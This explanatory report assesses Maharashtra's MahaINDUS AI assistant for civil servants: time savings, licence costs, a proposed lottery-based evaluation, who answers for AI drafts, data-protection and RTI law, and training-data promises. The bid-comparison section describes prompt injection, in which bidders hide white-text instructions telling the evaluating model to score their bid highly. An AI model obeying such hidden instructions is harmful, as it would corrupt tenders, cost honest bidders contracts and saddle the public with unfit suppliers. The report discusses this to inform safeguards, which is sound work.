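Suppose a file takes 20 working days to reach a decision, and an assistant section officer spends three hours of that writing the first noting. If Indus halves the writing time, it saves 90 minutes out of 140 working hours, or about 1 percent. For most of the 20 days, the file is sitting on someone's desk or awaiting an answer from the Finance Department. The officer gains 90 minutes for other work, but the citizen whose letter started the file gets a decision only slightly sooner.

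The delay can even shift to more senior officials. Suppose an under secretary can review 15 files a day, and Indus lets assistants with a backlog send up 16 a day instead of 12. The under secretary's pile would then grow by one file a day. Summaries might help the under secretary read faster, but a language model also makes it very easy to write longer notes, which take more time to read.

Researchers found a similar gap at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, which gave an AI assistant to randomly selected customer-service staff. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports that these staff identified the customer's problem 8.2 percent faster, but their chats were only 1.1 percent shorter overall.

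The gap is larger in software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied programmers who used AI tools. The programmers' coding activity rose by up to 180 percent, but they started only 50 percent more projects and released 30 percent more software, according to MIT Sloan. The researchers attribute the difference to the steps that still depend on people. They also found that the extra software had not yet increased total app use. Government files differ from apps, but they also have to pass through people, who have no more working hours than before.

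Unlike the Pakistani judges, assistant section officers cannot finish cases themselves, which is another reason not to expect the same increase in Maharashtra. Indus is more likely to speed up decisions where drafting takes most of the time. Japanese ministries, for instance, took an average of seven hours and 16 minutes to draft answers to questions from members of parliament, partly because officials had to research the law and earlier answers. The Straits Times' *Japan govt launches large-scale Gen AI pilot programme for civil servants* says the Japanese government is adding a drafting tool for this. Replies to RTI requests and to questions in its own legislature would be good places for Maharashtra to look for similar savings.

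The state is also trying to reduce waiting time directly. An August resolution limits approval chains to three tiers in all departments and tells them to shorten processing times for public services, according to *Maharashtra's 5 Key Process Reforms for Faster Services* (2026). If a file now passes through five officers and waits three days with each, removing two of them would save six days, more than any drafting software could.

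### How many minutes would pay for a licence

The first-year cost of Indus is about ₹22,500 per official. Suppose it costs the state ₹12 lakh a year to employ that official, including allowances and pension contributions, for 220 days of seven hours. The licence then costs 1.875 percent of the official's employment cost, so the saving has to equal 1.875 percent of the working day:

(₹22,500 ÷ ₹12,00,000) × 420 minutes = 7.9 minutes a day.

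The ₹12 lakh figure is an assumption, and junior staff will cost less than senior officers. The table shows the result for other levels of pay and for a case where the state pays for all 2,500 licences but officials use only half.

| Yearly cost of employing one official | Minutes a day needed if all use Indus | Minutes a day needed if half use it |
|---|---|---|
| ₹8 lakh | 11.8 | 23.6 |
| ₹12 lakh | 7.9 | 15.8 |
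| ₹18 lakh | 5.3 | 10.5 |

If the state could cancel the unused half, the middle figure in the last column would drop from 15.8 minutes to about 10, so monthly login checks would be useful. If the price rose to Sarvam's standard rate in the second year, the requirement would increase to about 13 minutes even with full use.

A 20-hour training course like the one in Brasília takes 1,200 minutes, or 5.5 minutes per working day over the first year. Including that time, an official on ₹12 lakh would have to save more than 13 minutes a day. The course is probably still worth it, since the trained judges in Pakistan logged in over five times as often as the others, but the state should count the training hours against any time saved.

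On these figures, Indus could plausibly pay for itself. Even half the Japanese saving, 11 minutes a day, would cover the licence if everyone used it. If half the accounts were idle, the remaining users would each need to save about 16 minutes a day, and the evidence that they would is much weaker. Mistakes also reduce the gain, since an official who spends 40 minutes repairing one bad draft loses a working week of savings at 7.9 minutes a day.

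Saving officials eight minutes doesn't reduce the state's spending, because it pays them the same salaries either way. The benefit depends on what they do with the time. At the Department for Work and Pensions, 89 percent of those who saved time said they used it for other work, and about 60 percent used some of it to plan or to improve the quality of their work.

### A test using eOffice records

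Maharashtra could measure the effect of Indus by giving offices access at different times and comparing their files. *Courts of Tomorrow* (2024), the plan for the first stage of a trial in Pakistan, randomly assigned 487 judges to get JudgeGPT first and 492 to get it about six months later. Everyone who signed up would eventually get the tool, which makes this kind of test much easier to defend to staff than one that permanently denies some of them access.

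To test Indus, the state could list 500 desks that already work fully in eOffice and draw lots to decide which 250 start using it in February 2027 and which 250 start in August. It should assign whole desks rather than individual officials, because an official with an account would soon be drafting for colleagues without one. If the state has already handed out all the accounts, it could reassign the idle ones. Half the desks in each group could get training specific to their work, to check whether the Pakistani result holds in a secretariat.

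For each desk, the evaluators should use eOffice's log of file movements to measure how long it takes from a letter's arrival to the first signed noting and to the final decision. They should also count the files that senior officers send back, which would help identify desks that look fast because they pass on poor drafts. They should compare leave applications with other leave applications, and policy files with policy files. They should include officials who never log in, since the state pays for them too. They would also need experienced officers to check a sample of the replies for errors without knowing which desks had Indus.

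Comparing 2027 with 2026 would be misleading because the state is also changing its procedures. Most of those changes were unfinished in late November, and Prokerala reports that Fadnavis wants citizens to notice the difference by 26 January. If a lottery decided which desks got Indus first, the reforms should affect both groups about equally. The desks waiting for Indus could still use MAHA-AI, so the test would measure what Indus adds to the assistant the state already has. The department needs to know this before it renews the contract.

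With 500 desks, the test would have roughly an 80 percent chance of detecting a 6 percent change in average file times, assuming these still differ by about 25 percent from desk to desk after adjusting for each desk's earlier speed. Indus could well cut the time to the first noting by more than 6 percent. Its effect on the time to a final decision may be too small to detect, in which case the state would do better to look for the delay in its approval chains.

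## Who answers for a draft, and what happens to the data

An official who accepts a draft from MahaINDUS still has to sign it, and people disagree about how much protection that gives.

On one view, a signature provides as much accountability as it did before officials used AI. Senior officers have always signed text that someone else wrote, and whoever signs a note answers for it, whether the first draft came from an assistant section officer, a template or AI. More senior officers can still object in their own notes.

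The opposing view is that signing turns into a formality once drafts are fluent and time is short. A weak draft from a junior usually looks weak, and officers learn whose work to check, but a language model's mistakes come in the same polished Marathi as everything else. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) reviews 41 such policies and concludes that people mostly can't do the checking the policies require. It also argues that the policies let governments adopt faulty tools and then blame the staff who use them.

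### How often people catch mistakes

The experiments mostly support Green. In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 doctors 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained planted errors. The doctors missed about two thirds of the errors on average and sent 35 to 45 percent of the faulty drafts unedited.

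Training doesn't seem to solve the problem. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI. The half who saw AI advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases scored about 73 percent on diagnosis, compared with about 85 percent for those who saw correct advice.

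Both studies were small, tested only doctors, and used more planted errors than a good model makes today. But rarer errors may be harder to catch. *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) found that people looking for tools in pictures of cluttered objects missed 7 percent of them when half the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when only one picture in a hundred did. A better model is still worth having. If errors fall from 10 percent of drafts to 2 percent, and officials go from catching half of them to catching a quarter, the share of letters sent with errors falls from 5 percent to 1.5 percent.

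A longer approval chain helps less than it seems to. If three officers each missed two thirds of the errors independently, about 30 percent would get past all of them. In practice the figure would be higher, because the second officer sees that the first has signed, and all three read the same faulty text. Officers also have little time to check sources. An under secretary who clears 15 files in a seven-hour day has 28 minutes per file, and opening six cited orders at five minutes each would take 30.

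Designing the tool to show its sources matters more than adding another signature. A signature establishes who is to blame for a mistake, but officials are much more likely to find the mistake if the source is on the screen. Worledge and colleagues tested a court assistant that quoted its sources, and reviewers made fewer errors with it.

### Invented references in official papers

The Indian case closest to work on a Mantralaya file came before the Bombay High Court in October 2025. A central government tax officer had assessed the income of KMG Wires at ₹27.91 crore, though the company had declared ₹3.09 crore. The officer relied partly on three judgments that did not exist. The judges evidently suspected an AI tool, because they warned officers who make such decisions to check AI results before using them. They cancelled the assessment and sent it back for a fresh decision.

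Judges have made the same mistake. In December 2024, the income tax tribunal in Bengaluru issued an order in the Buckeye Trust case, then withdrew it about a week later because it cited judgments that did not exist. The press blamed ChatGPT, but the tribunal mentioned only inadvertent errors. In August 2025, a junior civil judge in Vijayawada cited four nonexistent rulings and later said they had been using an AI tool for the first time.

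The Andhra Pradesh High Court let the order in the Vijayawada case stand despite its invented references, because the judge had applied the correct legal principle. The Supreme Court took a harsher view in February 2026, saying that basing a decision on fake judgments would be misconduct and not merely an error. Officials who sign notings are not judges, but the Supreme Court's reasoning applies to them fairly well, because a citizen who wants to contest a decision has to be able to look up the rule behind it.

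Paying for expert advice does not guarantee accuracy either. Australia's employment department paid the consulting firm Deloitte about A$440,000 for a report on its system of welfare penalties. The report contained invented academic references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, spotted the invented references, and Deloitte refunded part of the fee in October 2025.

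Outsiders often find these errors, so nobody knows how many went unnoticed. Invented references are among the easier mistakes to catch, since anyone can search for a judgment and fail to find it. A citation to a GR that a later one has replaced is harder to catch, because a search would show that the GR exists.

### Three tasks with different stakes

#### Summarising an e-mail

Suppose a district official sends the secretariat a long message about building repairs, and mentions in the ninth paragraph that a relief camp will run out of drinking water on Friday. MahaINDUS summarises the repairs but leaves out the water shortage. The people in the camp bear the harm. An official who reads only the summary can't tell that the shortage was left out, but the sender can notice when no reply comes and telephone the secretariat.

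Most e-mails are less urgent than this, and the original is one click away. Nobody signs a summary, so signing offers no protection here. Officials can still reasonably use the tool to decide what to read first, but they should be more careful about using it to decide which e-mails to skip.

#### Answering an RTI request

A wrong answer to an RTI request goes out under an official's name to someone who asked because they didn't know the answer. In the earlier Satara hostel example, the reply gave a monthly grant of ₹110 per child when the right figure was ₹450. If the hostel houses 40 children and its owner relies on the reply, she could claim ₹13,600 a month too little.

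A Right to Information (RTI) applicant who suspects a mistake can appeal to a more senior officer within 30 days, and then to the State Information Commission, which has had tens of thousands of cases pending in recent years. The commission can fine the responsible official ₹250 a day, up to ₹25,000, for offences that include knowingly giving incorrect information. But an official who trusted a fluent draft did not know the information was wrong. The claim that the signatory answers for the draft is therefore weaker under RTI law than it sounds.

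A rule that officials attach every order a reply cites would help, and they could do so freely because GRs are public. The owner would open the 1994 order, see ₹190 where the reply has ₹110, and know that something was wrong. She still wouldn't learn of the 2003 increase, so the official would have to check for later amendments.

#### Comparing bids

Errors do the most harm in procurement. Suppose a tender requires 70 marks out of 100 to qualify and gives ten marks for each similar project a company has completed, up to three. One company lists three projects, but an annex shows that it never finished the third. If the bid evaluator in MahaINDUS counts all three, the company gets 74 marks instead of 64, qualifies, and wins on price.

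The runner-up loses a contract, and the public may get a supplier that can't do the work. The evaluation committee could notice only if someone opens the annex. Rival companies usually can't see one another's full bids, and officials may claim commercial confidence if asked for them. A losing bidder can complain to the department or petition the High Court. Since the Supreme Court's *Tata Cellular* judgment of 1994, however, judges have asked whether the process was fair and rational and have declined to rescore the bids. A bidder could plausibly argue that a committee that adopted a machine's marks without reading them never made a decision, but the winner may have started work before a court hears the case.

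Bidders also have a reason to manipulate the tool. A language model reads instructions and documents as one stream of text, so a company could hide a sentence in white type telling the model to rate its bid highly. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found similar hidden instructions in 17 research papers, aimed at AI tools that reviewers might use. Neither the state nor Sarvam appears to have explained publicly how the bid evaluator guards against this.

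The committee could get most of the benefit with less risk if members scored the bids before seeing the tool's comparison, then reread the bids wherever the scores differed. This would save less time, but errors by either the tool or the members would show up as disagreements.

#### The central government's drafting tool

The central government has published firmer rules for a less risky tool. In May the National e-Governance Division, an agency under the central IT ministry, invited bids for a system that drafts tender documents, suggests clauses and points out where a draft breaks procurement rules. Five firms cleared the initial scrutiny, according to Free Press Journal's *Five Firms Shortlisted For Govt AI Procurement Platform*. Officials keep final responsibility for reviewing and approving everything the system produces. The tender treats the system's output as a working draft and requires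 an audit trail of who generated, changed and approved each version.

The central tool is used before bidding starts, when mistakes are still easy to fix because companies can ask about clauses that make no sense and the department can issue a correction. Maharashtra's bid evaluator is used after the bids are in, yet the state has published no equivalent rule on final responsibility or audit trails for it.

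The central tender has its own weakness. Free Press Journal reports that the agency wants to cut preparation time by up to 80 percent, which would reduce ten days' work, including review, to two. It also wants far fewer questions from bidders. Fewer questions could mean that the drafts are clearer, but bidders' questions are also one way outsiders catch errors.

### The data protection law has mostly not started

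India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act became law in August 2023, but most of it was not yet in force when Fadnavis launched MahaINDUS. India Code's *The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* (2023) lists 13 May 2027 as the start date for nearly all the duties that matter for government files. *Phased Implementation under Rule 1(2) of the Digital Personal Data Protection Rules*, a timetable from Delhi's Department of Information Technology for the Delhi government's own departments, lists the matching rules as starting a day later.

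| Provision | Starts | Effect on the state |
|---|---|---|
| Data Protection Board | November 2025 | The Board exists, but can't yet investigate breaches |
| Consent managers | November 2026 | Little, since the state often needs no consent |
| Security safeguards and notice of breaches | May 2027 | The state must comply |
| Accuracy of data used for decisions | May 2027 | The state must comply |
| Deleting data no longer needed | May 2027 | The state is exempt |
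| A person's right to see or correct their data | May 2027 | Only for data processed with consent |

The Act distinguishes a data fiduciary, which decides why and how to process personal data, from a data processor, which processes it on the fiduciary's behalf. For MahaINDUS, Maharashtra is probably the fiduciary and Sarvam the processor. The state would then answer for Sarvam's handling of the data, regardless of their contract.

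Under section 7 the state may process personal data without consent to perform any function under any law. That covers much of the Mantralaya's work, so an official can usually put a pensioner's file into MahaINDUS without asking the pensioner. People have a right to learn which companies have received their data only if they gave it by consent, so the pensioner could not use that right to find out that Sarvam had processed the file.

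The accuracy duty may prove the most useful protection. From May 2027, the state must ensure that personal data is complete and accurate if it is likely to use the data to make a decision about the person concerned. If scanning software misreads a birth date and an official refuses a pension because of it, the pensioner could complain that the state broke this duty, without having to show which program or person made the mistake.

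The exemption on deletion is more worrying. The Act normally requires a fiduciary to erase data it no longer needs and to make its processor do the same, but section 17(4) exempts the state from both duties. If Maharashtra stops using Sarvam, this part of the Act won't require the company to delete the state's files, so the contract will have to. The central government can also exempt a state body from the whole Act on grounds such as security and public order, and most of the duties don't apply to the investigation of offences.

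Section 43A of the Information Technology Act 2000 applies until May 2027, as Vaish Associates' *Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023 Phase II Commences* (2026) explains. It lets people claim compensation from a company that carelessly handles sensitive personal data, so it could cover Sarvam but not a government department. On the day the 2023 Act's new duties start, fines will replace this right to compensation, up to ₹250 crore for poor security and ₹200 crore for failing to report a breach. The 2023 Act counts the state as a "person", so the Data Protection Board could in principle fine a Maharashtra department. The money would go to the central government, not to the person whose file leaked.

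### Whether citizens can ask for prompts and drafts

Citizens can probably use the Right to Information (RTI) Act to obtain the prompts officials type into MahaINDUS and the drafts it returns, if the state has kept them. The Act covers material in any form, including e-mails, opinions and electronic data, as long as a public authority holds or controls it. Citizens can already obtain file notings. It shouldn't matter that the prompts and drafts are on a company's servers if the state can retrieve them. No Indian court or information commission appears to have ruled on the point. In Britain, the magazine New Scientist obtained the ChatGPT prompts of the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, through a freedom of information request in March 2025, but the decision to release them doesn't bind anyone in India.

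Deletion is the practical obstacle, because the RTI Act entitles people to information that exists, and an office doesn't have to recreate what it has erased. If an official copies a draft into eOffice and MahaINDUS deletes the conversation a month later, the file will show only the official's name, and nobody could tell which sentences a model wrote or what the official asked it. In July 2025, the Kerala High Court told its district courts to log every use of AI, including the tool used and how a person checked the result. Maharashtra has published no comparable rule for its officials.

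The other obstacle is that officials may now withhold any "information which relates to personal information", because the data protection Act changed the clause that made them disclose it when the larger public interest justified this, according to Legal 500's *No Explicit Journalism Exemption In India's DPDP Law* (2026). The change took effect in November 2025, eighteen months before the duties that protect people's data. Many prompts will contain somebody's name, so officials would often have grounds to refuse a request.

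Business Standard's *RTI vs privacy* points out that section 8(2) of the RTI Act still allows disclosure of exempt information where the public interest outweighs the harm. Officials can also black out the names and release the rest, which would usually leave enough of a prompt to show what the official had asked.

Several petitioners want the Supreme Court to strike down the change. At a hearing on 7 August, the advocate Prashant Bhushan argued that officials could now withhold details of welfare schemes and ration cards merely by calling them personal information, Outlook India's *SC Seeks Centre's Response On Pleas Challenging Changes Made In RTI* reports. The government's defenders reply that the change brings the RTI Act into line with the fundamental right to privacy. The court has refused to suspend the amendment in the meantime. Legal 500 cites reports that the central government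 is open to amending the data protection law, so the law could change before May.

### What Maharashtra's AI policy requires

The state cabinet approved an AI policy on 29 April 2026, before the state bought Indus. The policy mostly concerns investment and jobs. The Hitavada's *Mah announces AI policy, envisages Rs 10,000 cr investment* (2026) reports one firm obligation for government tools, an annual "AI readiness audit" of every department. The policy also promises a permanent framework for ethical AI, which the IT minister, Ashish Shelar, called the first of its kind in any Indian state.

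A readiness audit normally examines whether an organisation has the data, computers and trained staff to use AI, so a department could pass one while sending out wrong RTI replies every week. The audit would be more useful if auditors also checked every citation in 50 AI-assisted files from each department and published the error rate. Rules on review, logs and telling citizens that AI helped to write a letter would belong in the ethical framework, but the state does not appear to have published it.

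The central government's guidelines set a slightly higher standard, though they don't bind the state. According to the version published by the Press Information Bureau, humans should keep meaningful control over AI systems "wherever possible", with effective oversight. Green's objection applies fully to this wording, because a department could claim to comply by pointing to the signature at the bottom of the page.

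### The promise not to train on government data

According to Rediff, the August government resolution includes the promise to keep government data in India. The promise not to train models on that data has weaker support, because it appears only in Swarnim Pradesh's report of the October launch, and Sarvam AI doesn't mention training in its own announcement.

Sarvam's terms for the public are different. The company trains its models on users' prompts, uploads and outputs unless they opt out, according to Sarvam AI's *Privacy Policy* (2026), which it updated a week before the Maharashtra approval became public. Confusingly, the heading above this rule is "Default Policy: Opt-In". Sarvam may also send personal data abroad, including to American cloud companies. Users have to judge for themselves whether an answer is accurate, and Sarvam recommends human review.

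This doesn't contradict the promise to Maharashtra, because the policy excludes enterprise accounts, whose terms are in each customer's agreement. If MahaINDUS is such an account, its terms are in an agreement that neither side has published.

The public terms do create a risk for the majority of officials, who have no MahaINDUS account. Any of them can open the free Indus app, which has nearly the same name and comes from the same company. An official who pastes a confidential noting into the app gives Sarvam permission, by default, to train on that noting. The state could reduce this risk by sending staff a one-page instruction and blocking the public app on office computers.

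Sarvam AI lists two security certifications, ISO 27001 and SOC 2 Type II. Outside auditors examine how a company manages access and security for both, so they are evidence of basic care, but they don't establish that Maharashtra's files stayed out of a training set. The same list describes Sarvam as a "Significant Data Fiduciary" notified under section 10 of the data protection Act. Section 10 doesn't take effect until May 2027, so the state should ask what that claim refers to.

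No contract clause, audit report or logging rule that backs the no-training promise appears to be public. A good clause would cover training a new model, adjusting an existing one with government text, and having Sarvam's staff read conversations to judge the quality of answers. It would also cover ratings. When a user of the public service clicks thumbs up or thumbs down, Sarvam may keep the whole conversation to improve its products, so an official who rates an answer could send Sarvam a file without realising it. The clause should also require a log of every copy of the data that leaves the state's workspace.

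The state could run a partial test without Sarvam's help. It could enter invented sentences in MahaINDUS, each containing a random phrase that exists nowhere else, and wait for Sarvam to release the weights of its next model. NIC could then compare the probability the model assigns to each planted phrase with the probability it assigns to similar phrases that nobody entered. Clearly higher scores for the planted phrases would suggest that Sarvam had trained the model on text entered in MahaINDUS. Finding no clear difference would tell the state little, because a model often retains no trace of a sentence that appeared only once in its training data.
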